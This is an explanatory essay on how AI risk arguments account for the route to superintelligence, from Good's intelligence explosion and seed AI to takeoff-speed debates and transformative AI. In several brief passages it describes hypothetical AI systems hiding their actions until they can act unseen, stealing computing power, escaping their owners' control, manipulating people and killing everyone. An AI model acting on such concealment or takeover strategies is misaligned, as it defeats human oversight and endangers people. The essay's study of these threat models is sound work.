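# How AI Risk Arguments Explain the Route to Superintelligence in the Deep Learning Era

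## What did "superintelligence" mean, and how was a seed AI meant to reach it?

An AI risk argument is an argument that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Philosophers and computer scientists have put forward many versions, and most of them rest on three premises:

1. The capability premise: AI will become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, because it can outthink and overpower anyone who might stop it.
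2. The aims premise: an AI with that much power might pursue goals that conflict with human interests.
3. The correction premise: people will fail to notice or repair the harmful aims in time.

One can accept any of these and reject the others. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) expects AI to gain power very suddenly but insists that the result could be good or bad, depending on the AI's goals.

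This section covers the capability premise, especially how AI would become so powerful. The route matters partly because it determines how fast AI would improve, which affects whether anyone can correct a mistake. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that larger jumps from one model to the next would take away society's chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. If AI systems build their own successors, a single system with bad aims could also corrupt all the later ones.

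### Superintelligence, human-level AI and how developers make a model

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. Human-level AI roughly matches a capable person across most of that work. Both terms require broad ability, so a program that beats every human at chess but can do nothing else is neither. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the word "superintelligence" standard with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

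In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts that AI will improve itself dramatically, finds that most believers expect a superintelligence to exceed human intelligence by several orders of magnitude. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, for instance, set the minimum at a hundred to a thousand times the human level. But nobody has a scale on which "a hundred times as intelligent" has a clear meaning. Thorstad notes that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, so if intelligence rose in proportion to hardware, computers became about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which few people would accept. The capability premise doesn't need such a scale, because it requires only that AI could defeat or displace humanity in practice. The lack of a scale is a bigger problem for the mathematical versions of the argument,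 which treat intelligence as a quantity that grows.

The AI systems at the centre of today's debate are large neural networks. Such a network is a long series of arithmetic operations that depends on billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers start with random values and use a training algorithm to adjust them, rather than choosing them by hand. During pretraining, they feed the network an enormous body of text, and at each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment (a "token"). The algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After trillions of tokens, the network predicts text very well, which has required it to learn a good deal of grammar, factual knowledge and reasoning.

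Developers usually follow pretraining with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, and people or automatic checks score the attempts. A check might run a program the model has written to test whether it works. The algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Inference compute is the number of operations used to run the finished model. By a similar rule, the same model needs about 200 billion operations for each token it generates, and the total rises quickly if it generates thousands of tokens of reasoning before its answer.

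Writers worked out the classical route to superintelligence before anyone had built a large language model, and they usually had in mind a program that people would design part by part.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The argument begins with the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that later authors usually date to 1965, was hopeful about the prospect: he opened with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. His case for an explosion fills a single paragraph. Step by step, it runs as follows:

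1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, a machine that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can.
4. Those machines would be better designers in their turn, and could design better machines still.
5. So there would be an "intelligence explosion", and machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

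Good did not spell out step 4, but Ord calls it implicit in the passage, with one AI creating a second, the second creating a third, and each being better than the last at AI research, among other things. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. That condition contains early, brief versions of the aims premise and the correction premise.

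The weak point is the move from step 4 to step 5. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some measure of ability, its successor gains 10 points, the next gains 5, the next 2.5, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, but none reaches 120. An explosion also requires that the gains not shrink too fast, and Good offers no argument that they won't. He wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but Yudkowsky observes that many people have since questioned this.

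Good's argument also starts with the ultraintelligent machine already built. If humans must first build something far better than themselves at everything, that is the hard part, and the argument doesn't explain how to do it.

### The program that rewrites itself

The seed AI proposal was that humans would build a much weaker system that could take over its own construction. They would not need to build a superintelligence, or even a human-level AI, themselves.

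In *Re: AI*, a message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky (1999) said he had invented the term "seed AI" and briefly described how one would work. A seed AI understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its overall architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses the added intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it either exhausts the available hardware or becomes intelligent enough to create nanotechnology, with which it could build its own infrastructure. By 2001, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a book-length plan for giving such a system benevolent goals, treated it as a background assumption that AI might pass the human level by an enormous margin, and do so quickly by human standards.

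The fullest account came a year later. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, defined a seed AI as one designed for "self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Self-understanding comes first in that definition for a reason, since a program that changes its own code without knowing what the code is for will mostly break itself. Yudkowsky distinguished four degrees of understanding:

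1. The AI can alter code without altering the method that the code carries out. Optimizing compilers, the tools that make ordinary programs run faster, already do this, and he did not count it as real understanding.
2. The AI knows what a piece of code is for. It can see, for example, that two programs store a list in different ways and serve the same purpose.
3. The AI can connect the usefulness of a mental operation, such as how quickly it recalls a concept, to the particular algorithm behind it. It can then invent and test new algorithms.
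4. The AI understands how its intelligence arises from the whole system, down to the source code. It can invent a new mental process that adds to its intelligence, and fit that process into the rest.

Even at the fourth stage, he cautioned, nothing guarantees that the AI's inventions improve on what its programmers have already done.

Yudkowsky explains why one rewrite should make the next one easier by distinguishing weak from strong self-improvement. His example of the weak kind is human culture. Knowledge has accumulated faster and faster because knowing more makes it easier to learn more, but the brains that do the learning have stayed much the same. A seed AI's self-improvement would be strong because the AI would improve the thing that makes the improvements. If it finds a better way to search for good designs, it will use that method in later searches, including searches for better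 search methods.

But this is only a reason to expect *some* further gain. Whether the process continues depends on what Yudkowsky called the ladder question, which asks whether climbing one rung lets the AI find enough new improvements to reach the next. If it does, a small first step can have huge effects. If not, the AI uses up the improvements it can find and stops until its programmers help it along. Yudkowsky expected the AI to stall in this way in the early stages, when humans would do nearly all the useful work. He warned against hoping to bootstrap from "an unintelligent core", and described recursive self-improvement as a consequence of seed AI rather than an easy way to build one.

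He thought that an AI would have advantages as a programmer well before it matched humans in general. Humans did not evolve to write software, and he compared a human programmer to a blind painter who places one pixel at a time. A seed AI could have a built-in sense for code, much as people have sight. It would also run on chips that perform billions of sequential steps a second, whereas neurons fire at most about 200 times a second. Its owners could also buy more hardware. On the figures he used, the prefrontal capacity of the human line took five million years to grow about sixfold, while computing power that doubles every eighteen months grows sixfold in 3.9 years.

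Yudkowsky thought the human level was the least likely place for an AI's self-improvement to stop. Humans are the first species in their line to become intelligent enough to build a technological culture, and there is no reason to think that evolution reached a limit on minds in general when it produced them. For an AI to stop at that level, every way of improving would have to run out at the same point, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

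This is a good argument for a limited conclusion. It gives some reason to expect that AI which reaches the human level will go beyond it, but no reason to expect this to take a week rather than fifty years. Yudkowsky admitted that he had "no idea" where open-ended self-improvement would begin, or how fast progress would be afterwards. The case for speed depends on the ladder, and he had no measurements of the distance between its rungs.

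The scheme also assumes that the machine has parts its makers understand and can let it inspect. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Milestones for GISAI*, listed the project's early goals as getting the parts to work in isolation and then getting them to produce a single "choreographed" thought, in which the builders arranged every step in advance. Today's language models are not like this, and Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, find no evidence that these models have complete access to their own workings.

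### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gave the dispute about speed a simple mathematical form:

*rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance*

Optimization power is the amount of design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit from its current level.

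A toy example illustrates the formula. Suppose an AI starts with an intelligence score of 1, and every ten units of effort raise the score by one point. If a human team supplies one unit of effort a month, the score rises steadily by 0.1 a month, indefinitely, and reaches 2 after ten months.

Now suppose the AI does the design work itself, so the effort each month equals its current score. If recalcitrance stays at 10, the score grows by a constant percentage and doubles about every seven months. If each improvement also makes the next one easier, so recalcitrance equals 10 divided by the score, the rate of change is the score squared divided by 10. After *t* months the score is 10/(10 − *t*), which grows without bound as month ten approaches.

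| Months | Humans do the work, recalcitrance constant | AI does the work, recalcitrance constant | AI does the work, recalcitrance falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 1.90 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 1.99 | 2.69 | 100 |

Growth could follow the curve for some distance before a physical limit or a shortage intervenes, even though no real quantity becomes infinite. Bostrom's illustration has the same shape. As Thorstad reports it, the first doubling takes seven and a half months, and the curve turns vertical at month 18, days after passing a thousandfold gain.

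But now suppose that improvements get harder to find, so that recalcitrance rises in step with the score. The AI still does all the work, and its effort grows every month, but the extra effort cancels the extra difficulty. The score rises by 0.1 a month, just as it did with the human team. Self-improvement alone is therefore not enough for an explosion. Whether one happens depends on how recalcitrance changes as the machine gets better, which the formula doesn't specify. The formula is closer to a definition than a theory, because once recalcitrance means effort per unit of progress, progress must equal effort divided by recalcitrance.

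Bostrom knew this, and he gave separate reasons to expect low recalcitrance and high optimization power. He used "takeoff" to mean the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it, and he sorted possible takeoffs by length. A fast one takes minutes, hours or days, and a moderate one takes months or years. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading guide to his chapter on the subject, gives decades or centuries for a slow one. According to Thorstad, Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff highly likely.

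One of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance is that an AI trained on a small database could improve quickly if its developers gave it a large library to read. Thorstad grants that this can happen but doubts that it can continue long enough to produce a superintelligence. A reader who commented on *Superintelligence 6* similarly objected that stocks of unused hardware and unread text give a boost only once, so the case for a fast takeoff has to rest on a huge increase in optimization power. That seems right. The increase would come from the AI itself, once it did most of the work of improving itself, so the argument again depends on whether the AI's added effort can exceed the added difficulty.

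Computer chips are a discouraging precedent for an intelligence explosion. Thorstad cites an economic study which found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving on schedule only because the industry put ever more labour and money into research. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance rose steeply and optimization power rose to match, with no explosion. An AI that improves its own software might do better because, unlike a chip, it could add to its own research effort, but those who expect an explosion still need to show that it would.

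Bostrom considered several routes to superintelligence besides self-improving software: the emulation of whole human brains on computers, the biological enhancement of human cognition, brain-computer interfaces, and networks of people and machines that might become superintelligent collectively.

### Returns on reinvestment, and the debate with Hanson

A year before Bostrom's book, Yudkowsky had tried to specify what an intelligence explosion depends on. His answer was the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much more cognitive work an AI can do after it uses some of its work to give itself faster computers or better algorithms.

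He laid out the possible answers using *k*, a quantity from nuclear physics. When an atom splits in a pile of uranium, it releases neutrons that may split other atoms, and *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. He described three cases for AI.

If *k* is below 1, the result is a "fizzle". Many computing problems require exponentially more effort for each further step of progress, so an AI that invests work *w* in itself might gain only the logarithm of *w*. If *w* is 1,000, the gain is about 6.908, using the natural logarithm. Reinvesting that gain raises the total return to only 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing.

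If *k* is slightly above 1, the result is "combustion". The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for many decades as clever people have made discoveries and reinvested the proceeds. On this view, there is no reason for a change from brains to silicon to alter the pattern. AI would take over a small share of the world's mental work and then a larger one, and growth would speed up gradually.

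If *k* is well above 1, there is an explosion. In this story, the first AI to get sustained returns rewrites its own software, or buys or steals a great deal of computing power, without waiting for new chip factories. When these easy gains run out, it is clever enough to predict the structure of proteins. It orders custom-made ones from laboratories by email and uses them to build molecular machinery. Predicting the structure of single proteins has since turned out not to require general intelligence. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, a narrow tool, largely solved that problem in 2020.

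The speed of a chain reaction also depends on how long each round takes. In the first man-made chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly only because a small share of the neutrons came out after a delay. If the prompt neutrons, which are released almost immediately, had given the same *k* on their own, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of an AI's self-improvement likewise depends on how long each round of reinvestment takes as well as how much it returns, a point that Ord's recent growth models develop. An AI that can improve by editing its software completes each round far faster than one that has to wait for a factory.

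Yudkowsky attributed the combustion view, roughly, to the economist Robin Hanson, while noting that Hanson had not confirmed the description as fair. The two had debated the question on a blog in 2008, and the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange ("foom" is slang for a sudden takeoff). Hanson argued that progress comes from accumulating many parts, which different people and firms develop across a whole economy. Because no single insight accounts for most of the progress, he saw little reason to expect one project to leave everyone else behind. A single AI working to improve itself would be competing with billions of people and all their tools, and its contribution to computer science would at first be tiny by comparison.

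Hanson had predicted, from a model of an economy that runs on emulated human brains, that world output might come to double in somewhere between a month and a year. He and Yudkowsky disagreed less about whether AI would transform the world than about whether one system could do it by itself before anyone had time to respond.

Yudkowsky replied that the record of economic growth comes from a world in which nobody could improve the human brain. People have reinvested the gains from agriculture, science and computing in almost everything except larger brains, faster neurons or better mental algorithms. Even if growth has been steady under that restriction, it may not stay steady without it. He also appealed to evolution, which did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. The returns to further work on brains therefore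 do not seem to have collapsed, though he called this argument "incredibly oversimplified". The billions of competitors may not be able to make up for a difference in kind through numbers. He had remarked in 2002 that six humans have a fair advantage over one human, but one human has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees.

The reply seriously weakens the inference from past growth. If the improver has always been constant, history can't show what happens when it changes. But the reply does not show that *k* is large, and it does not answer much of Hanson's case. A self-improving AI would still depend on chips, data and ideas that other people produce, and its rivals could copy or buy many of its advances. The chimpanzee comparison helps only once the AI is already far ahead, and Hanson disputed that a single project could get that far ahead.

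The capability premise depends heavily on whether Yudkowsky or Hanson was right. In Yudkowsky's account, one program could acquire the power to defeat humanity, perhaps within days. In Hanson's, machines might still displace people, but as a growing share of the economy, with unprecedented upheaval and some time to react. Yudkowsky proposed in 2013 that both camps write down the return curves they assumed and check them against the historical evidence, which he presented as an open problem.

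## Why did risk arguments stop relying on a program that rewrites itself?

The seed AI proposal assumed that people would understand intelligence before they built it. In 2003, as Soares and Bensinger recall in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022), neural networks didn't work, and nothing else worked very well. It was reasonable to guess that researchers would stay stuck until they worked out what intelligence is. With that understanding, they could write a small, clean program and leave it to improve itself. Instead, researchers found fairly brute-force methods that produce a lot of intelligent behaviour, and they still understand very little about how the resulting systems work.

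### What a neural network would have to rewrite

A language model consists of a program and a set of parameters. People wrote the program, which sets out how the parameters turn text into predictions and how training adjusts them. It is short by the standards of modern software, and an engineer can read it. The parameters hold everything the model has learned about subjects such as French or chemistry.

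Yudkowsky's seed AI had to identify the purpose of each piece of its code and the particular algorithms behind its abilities. A neural network doing the same would have to work from its parameters, which are an enormous list of unlabelled numbers. A single number can affect many abilities, so a change that improves the model's arithmetic may damage its grammar. The practical way to check for such damage is to run the altered model on many examples, as training already does.

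In a 2023 forum debate about whether recursive self-improvement still mattered, one participant suggested that AI might learn to predict the effects of editing a model's weights, much as it has learned to predict how proteins fold. The original poster doubted this, arguing that working out which way to change each weight requires measuring the model's errors on real examples, so the shortcut would end up repeating the work of training. That argument is plausible but unproven.

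An AI could still rewrite the short program. Another participant argued that this is the proper comparison with a seed AI, because the parameters resemble compiled code, the machine-readable output that programmers rarely edit by hand. But the AI can't be sure that a new design works until someone trains a large network with it. One sceptic estimated that testing each serious candidate would cost over $2 million, and guessed that the search would take several thousand candidates. On those figures, the search would cost several billion dollars, whereas a seed AI was supposed to improve itself just by editing its code.

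Some improvements need far fewer resources. An AI can write faster code for the same calculations, build tools for itself or choose better training examples. Researchers also try most ideas on small networks first. AI can therefore help to improve AI, but each large step takes money, chips and time. As with the neutrons in Fermi's pile, the speed of growth depends as much on how long each round takes as on how much it adds.

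### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind published in October 2017, was the first big test of whether the old arguments fit the new methods. Earlier versions had learned from human experts' games and used one network to propose moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both and started with only the rules.

AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself. At each turn, it used its neural network's predictions to search through possible continuations, and the search usually found a better move than the network's first choice. Training then adjusted the network to predict what the search had found, which improved the next search. The program passed the human level after three days. This feedback loop was powerful, but AlphaGo Zero never changed its own code, and its method of learning stayed the same throughout.

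In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the dispute with Hanson. As he understood it, Hanson expected accumulated human knowledge to hold back any sudden gain in AI, yet AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of Go knowledge and played better without it. Hanson also expected capable AI to need components from many firms, but a single laboratory had built AlphaGo Zero with a simple design. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far better than any human. Yudkowsky had based most of his case for a sudden takeoff on self-improvement, but he now wrote that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM".

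Hanson replied that the question was still whether one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. Computer science has long had simple, general tools that outperform people at specific jobs, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and he saw AlphaGo Zero as another of these. Software that does many different things is usually a complicated combination of simple tools, and its details matter more than its overall design. He said one should look at systems that have broad ability to learn whether broad ability needs that complexity.

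Hanson was right that Go could not settle this. Go has exact rules, and a program can practise it indefinitely at almost no risk, but neither is true of most of the world economy. Yudkowsky granted that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo is not a general AI. His point about speed still holds, because AlphaGo showed that ability can jump without a program rewriting itself.

Large language models have since provided the broad systems that Hanson asked for, but they don't fully support either man's view. The program that trains one is short and general, which favours Yudkowsky. But the learned parameters are very complicated, which favours Hanson, and the models acquired their abilities from human writing, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned without human examples. One laboratory has not left all the others behind, either. *Lossy self-improvement*, a recent post on the newsletter Interconnects,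 counts two or perhaps three laboratories with access to the best models.

### Christiano's prosaic AI

A year before AlphaGo Zero, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made a case for concern that did not depend on a program rewriting itself. His essay *Prosaic AI Alignment* (2016) is about what would happen if people built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly what a human mind can, by applying known methods, such as reinforcement learning, with far more computing power. He used the term "prosaic" AGI for a system built this way, without any new insight into how intelligence works.

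Christiano put the chance of prosaic AGI at more than 10 percent. He thought the previous thirty years had shown that learning algorithms with plenty of data and computation do surprisingly well compared with approaches that require people to understand how to think. If prosaic AGI was possible, he saw a significant chance of broadly human-level AI within ten to twenty years.

He illustrated the danger with an automated company. Its owners use reinforcement learning to train it to maximize profit, because profit is easier to measure than human wishes. At first the law restrains it and its shareholders get rich. As the methods improve, such companies outcompete human organizations at making goods, influencing governments and manipulating people. Eventually they are more powerful than their owners or the police, and nobody knows how to make them pursue anything except the profit they were trained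 to maximize.

In this story, the systems improve because people keep training better ones, rather than by rewriting themselves. The capability premise therefore requires only that ordinary training will produce capable enough systems. Christiano did not show that it would, and his 10 percent was a modest claim. But if he was right, researchers could study the danger in systems they already had. Some researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, thought that such systems were probably impossible to make safe and that people would first need to understand intelligence much more deeply.

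### How slow is a slow takeoff?

Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) replaced the vague question of whether AI would arrive suddenly with a test people could bet on. He proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles.

World output grows about 3 percent a year, which doubles it in a little over 23 years. Doubling it in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year. If growth runs at 10, 20, 30 and 50 percent in successive years and then reaches 100 percent, output multiplies by about 2.6 over the first four years, so the takeoff is slow. If growth instead stays at 3 percent until the year it reaches 100 percent, the takeoff is fast.

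The word "slow" is misleading here. AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, compares the test with Bostrom's definitions, under which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries. Christiano's slow takeoff could transform the world within a few years. He stressed that AI has larger effects sooner in a slow takeoff, because weaker systems are already changing everything before the strongest ones exist.

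His argument for expecting it is short:

1. It is easier to build a slightly worse version of something, so before any incredibly powerful AI there will probably be a slightly less powerful one.
2. The slightly less powerful AI would have almost as large an effect on the world.
3. So the world will already be changing very fast when the incredibly powerful AI arrives.

The same reasoning applies to self-improvement. AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it, and will already have sped up research. A strong self-improver would then have to compete with a world that had been using weaker ones for years, whereas Yudkowsky's story depends on it facing no such competition.

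Christiano thought human evolution was the best counterexample to smooth progress. Chimpanzees are slightly worse than humans in many respects, yet they have built nothing close to a civilization. But he argued that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI companies want useful products and will find whatever makes a system useful as early as they can, so AI's usefulness should increase more smoothly.

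### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, went further in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) and questioned whether the improvement should happen inside a single system. He described AI as a growing collection of services, each doing a bounded task. Developing AI is itself a set of tasks, so one service might prepare training data, another propose network designs, and others train and test the results. A better design service helps produce the next generation of every service, including its own replacement.

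That process is recursive improvement, and it could be very fast, but no agent in it inspects or alters itself. On this view, general intelligence is a general capacity to develop new abilities, and it belongs to the development process as a whole. People could therefore develop superintelligent abilities without building a superintelligent agent with its own aims.

Drexler separated the systems that do the improving from the systems being improved, which describes current AI development well. His emphasis on specialized services has held up less well, since companies now train one general model and use it for most of these jobs. Even if no agent is needed, someone may build one because it is convenient or profitable.

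### Yudkowsky against smoothness

In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay line by line in an online chat, which was later published with the conversation that followed (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). They agree that weaker systems will precede stronger ones, but disagree about step 2, the claim that a slightly weaker system has almost the same effect.

Yudkowsky offered several kinds of counterexample. By his estimate, chimpanzees share at least 95 percent of the human brain's design but have far less than 10 percent of humans' impact. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He also pointed to thresholds that depend on the world outside the AI. An AI that could hide only 95 percent of what it was doing would have good reason to wait until it could hide everything before acting.

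Yudkowsky also returned to the chain reaction, where a small difference in how many new neutrons each one produces has a large effect. If each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones, the reaction shrinks to less than a ten-thousandth of its original size after ten thousand rounds, while at 1.001 it grows about 22,000-fold. Similarly, a mediocre self-improver might come only a month, or an hour, before a great one.

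This is a sound objection to the idea that small changes in design always have small effects. It is weaker as a reason to expect an abrupt takeoff, because it ignores how long each round takes. At 1.001, the reaction needs about 693 rounds to double, which would take about 58 years if each round took a month. Fast takeoff requires returns well above the threshold or very short rounds, and training runs make short rounds hard to achieve.

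Yudkowsky also objected to measuring takeoff by economic output. He expected regulation and bureaucracy to keep most useful AI out of the economy, so growth would stay around 5 percent a year until an AI became able to ignore the rules and killed everyone. Christiano's test would then count the takeoff as fast even if AI research had advanced quite smoothly. This seems right, and it is a reason not to use the test as a measure of danger, since humanity could lose control of AI before growth rose at all.

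Yudkowsky wrote that arguments like Christiano's had left people unprepared for AlphaGo and GPT-3, an early large language model. Christiano replied that any predictions Yudkowsky's views implied for 2015 to 2020 were much more wrong than right. Neither man had written down many forecasts in advance, so both claims are hard to check. Christiano was not certain of his own view, and at one point gave a slow takeoff a 70 percent chance.

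### Was seed AI ever the point?

By 2022, people at OpenAI and elsewhere were asking why MIRI had spent so long on recursive self-improvement. Soares and Bensinger, who both worked at MIRI, answered that "expect seed AI", meaning a program that rewrites itself, had never been the important conclusion. Around 2008, MIRI was arguing with people who thought AI could not get far beyond humans, or that it could do so without disrupting the usual pace of growth. Self-improvement was a simple way to show that a sufficiently smart AI would soon far surpass humans.

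They think that conclusion still stands, but they now think people might stumble into building AI that can do extraordinary things before it does much self-improvement. If the first such AI has a messy enough mind, it might work out how to build deadly nanotechnology before it works out how to improve itself. They admit that MIRI was slow to see how far deep learning might go. Soares recalls that in January 2015 he put the chance of deep learning leading all the way to AGI between 10 and 40 percent.

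A commenter disputed the post's history. MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, had planned to build a seed AI. It was seeking money for the project on its website around 2006, and in a 2011 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky still pictured a small team in a basement whose AI becomes smart enough to reprogram itself. The commenter has the stronger case. Soares and Bensinger acknowledge that seed AI was Yudkowsky's top guess before deep learning, but the four degrees of code understanding seem too detailed to have been set out only to rebut an optimist about growth rates.

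Christiano raised a more important objection in the same comments. He agreed that AI would eventually improve itself, but thought MIRI was still relying on a particular version of that idea without defending it. When he proposed ways to make present-day systems safe, Soares and Yudkowsky tended to reply that the work would not help in "the regime that actually matters". That reply makes sense if a very different process will replace ordinary training, but otherwise making ordinary systems safe may be most of the problem.

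Christiano expected no such handover. He saw no reason for machines to master AI research long before other human jobs. They would write code and run experiments much as human researchers do, speeding up the work over years, and companies could copy one another's advances. Yudkowsky had once imagined that a seed AI would perceive code directly, as people see colours, but the coding systems of 2022 had learned from human programmers and used similar styles and tools. Christiano also made a testable forecast that by the time AI doubled the pace of AI research, similar systems would be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other fields.

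Soares answered that his expectation of a sudden jump did not depend much on self-improvement. Humans crossed some threshold that chimpanzees never did, and he expected AI to cross similar ones. Self-improvement is harder to start in a huge, opaque system than in a cleanly designed one, so it might not matter until AI was already dangerous. He guessed that he and Yudkowsky had earlier conflated the different thresholds, and he apologized for the confusion.

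The 2023 post noted that Yudkowsky's circle had once presented self-improvement as the main reason to expect a very fast takeoff. If that reason has weakened, confidence in a very fast takeoff should fall, but the post found little sign that it had. Defenders can point to some independent support from AlphaGo Zero and the chimpanzee comparison, but AlphaGo Zero involved a game with perfect feedback, and humans evolved only once, by a process quite unlike training.

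The 2023 debate left open the possibility that AI could speed up its own development. Several participants pointed out that even a limited stock of improvements could take AI far past humans before running out. Self-improvement later returned to the centre of the argument in the form of AI that does the work of AI researchers. *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that this is real but denies that it leads to a fast takeoff.

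Proponents of AI risk arguments thus still expect AI to become far more capable than people, but they no longer rely on the mechanism that Yudkowsky first proposed. With the seed AI, he at least had an account of how a weak system would become a strong one. Without it, they need another reason to think that training will bring AI to the human level and beyond.

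## What did "transformative AI" put in place of superintelligence?

One way to defend the capability premise is to weaken it. Anyone who argues from superintelligence has to explain how a machine would become vastly smarter than people, but a machine might not need to be that smart to transform the world. Holden Karnofsky (2016) named this less demanding idea "transformative AI" in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He was then leading Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that was about to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority and has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving.

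### Karnofsky's definition

Roughly, transformative AI is AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this leaves so much to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition, which AI meets if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

1. It could do everything that human scientists do, without their help, to develop another technology that people come to see as the main driver of such a transition.
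2. It could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of its wages, unaided and for about what it would cost to employ people.
3. It is itself the main driver of such a transition, for example as surveillance technology or autonomous weapons.

Neither definition strictly implies the other, but he thought that AI which met the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one too.

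He classified AI by its effects because he was deciding how a foundation should spend its money. A foundation wants to know how many people a development would affect and how deeply, so he started from the largest changes in history and asked whether AI could match them. This let him set aside questions such as whether a machine could be conscious, and include AI with large gaps in its abilities. A system that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments might speed up science enormously and still be useless at most jobs. It would not be a superintelligence, and its risks might differ, but a foundation would still have reason to prepare for it.

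The comparison with the industrial revolution sets a very high bar. In a later note, Open Philanthropy reported that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because they had heard so much about a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually means something far smaller. The note charts six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On those measures, the change after the first industrial revolution was much larger than the effect of the Black Death or the two world wars.

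The new term made the capability premise much less demanding, and therefore more likely to be true. The AI no longer had to be a single agent, since a large collection of programs could transform an economy, much as in Drexler's account of AI services. It could be bad at many things, and it didn't have to be much better than people at anything, provided it was cheap and plentiful.

But it also makes the premise less useful in an argument for catastrophe. Bad aims are enough to make a machine a mortal danger if it can outthink and overpower anyone who might stop it, but they may not be enough if it is only as important as the steam engine.

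### Levels of transformation

By the end of the 2010s, writers were using "transformative" for everything from office software to the end of human labour. Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, tried to sort out these uses. They argued that a transformative change is one that is practically irreversible, so that no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. Such changes vary in breadth, meaning how many parts of life they touch, and in how extreme they are. That gave them three levels:

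| Level | What the AI could cause | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Irreversible change mainly in one area, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative | Irreversible change in most important aspects of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | Change as broad as this, and extreme enough to alter the basic measures of human progress | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

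Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call their middle level "transformative AI", meaning something on the scale of electricity. This can mislead readers, because Karnofsky used the term for what corresponds to their top level, and debates about AI risk nearly always use it in his sense.

They thought that AI methods that already existed could reach the lowest level if governments used them widely for surveillance or for swarms of armed drones. The top level would probably require AI that could do most economically relevant tasks, either as one system or as many separate services.

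The levels rank changes by size, not by danger. Nuclear weapons are on the lowest level because they did little to change farming, medicine or office work, yet they are among the few inventions that could destroy a civilization. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone acknowledge a similar point, noting that AI surveillance might entrench authoritarian rule and that autonomous weapons might lead to a war between great powers.

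### Automated science and explosive growth

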